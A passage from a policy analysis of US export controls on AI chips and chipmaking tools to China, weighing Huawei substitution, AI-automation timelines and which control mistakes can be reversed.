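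But *S* may be different for tool controls. Chip controls give Chinese buyers a reason to switch to Huawei, while tool controls make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to meet that demand. If new tool controls slowed substitution overall, *S* would be negative. With *S* at −2, *B* at 10 and *W* at 4, the threshold falls from 0.54 to 0.25. If the controls mainly helped Chinese toolmakers grow, as Thompson concedes they eventually might, *S* would be positive and the threshold would rise again.

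Thompson's combination of unrestricted chip sales and strict controls on chipmaking tools therefore suits someone who expects automation in the mid-2030s or later. It would be a poor choice for someone who expects automation in 2028, because China could buy American chips just before the critical window, while the tool controls would limit Chinese factories only after it.

A government that doesn't know which timeline is right has to consider which mistakes it can correct. Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to look for policies that work in several scenarios or that they can reverse. Washington can resume chip sales within months, but it can't recall chips it has already sold, and Chinese factories keep their foreign chipmaking machines for many years. Tight controls can also have irreversible effects, because Chinese companies that have moved to Huawei's chips and software may not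 switch back. If people were still doing most AI research in 2030, Washington could resume chip sales while keeping the limits on chipmaking tools. If Huawei's memory shortage had ended by then, American chips might also take customers from Huawei.
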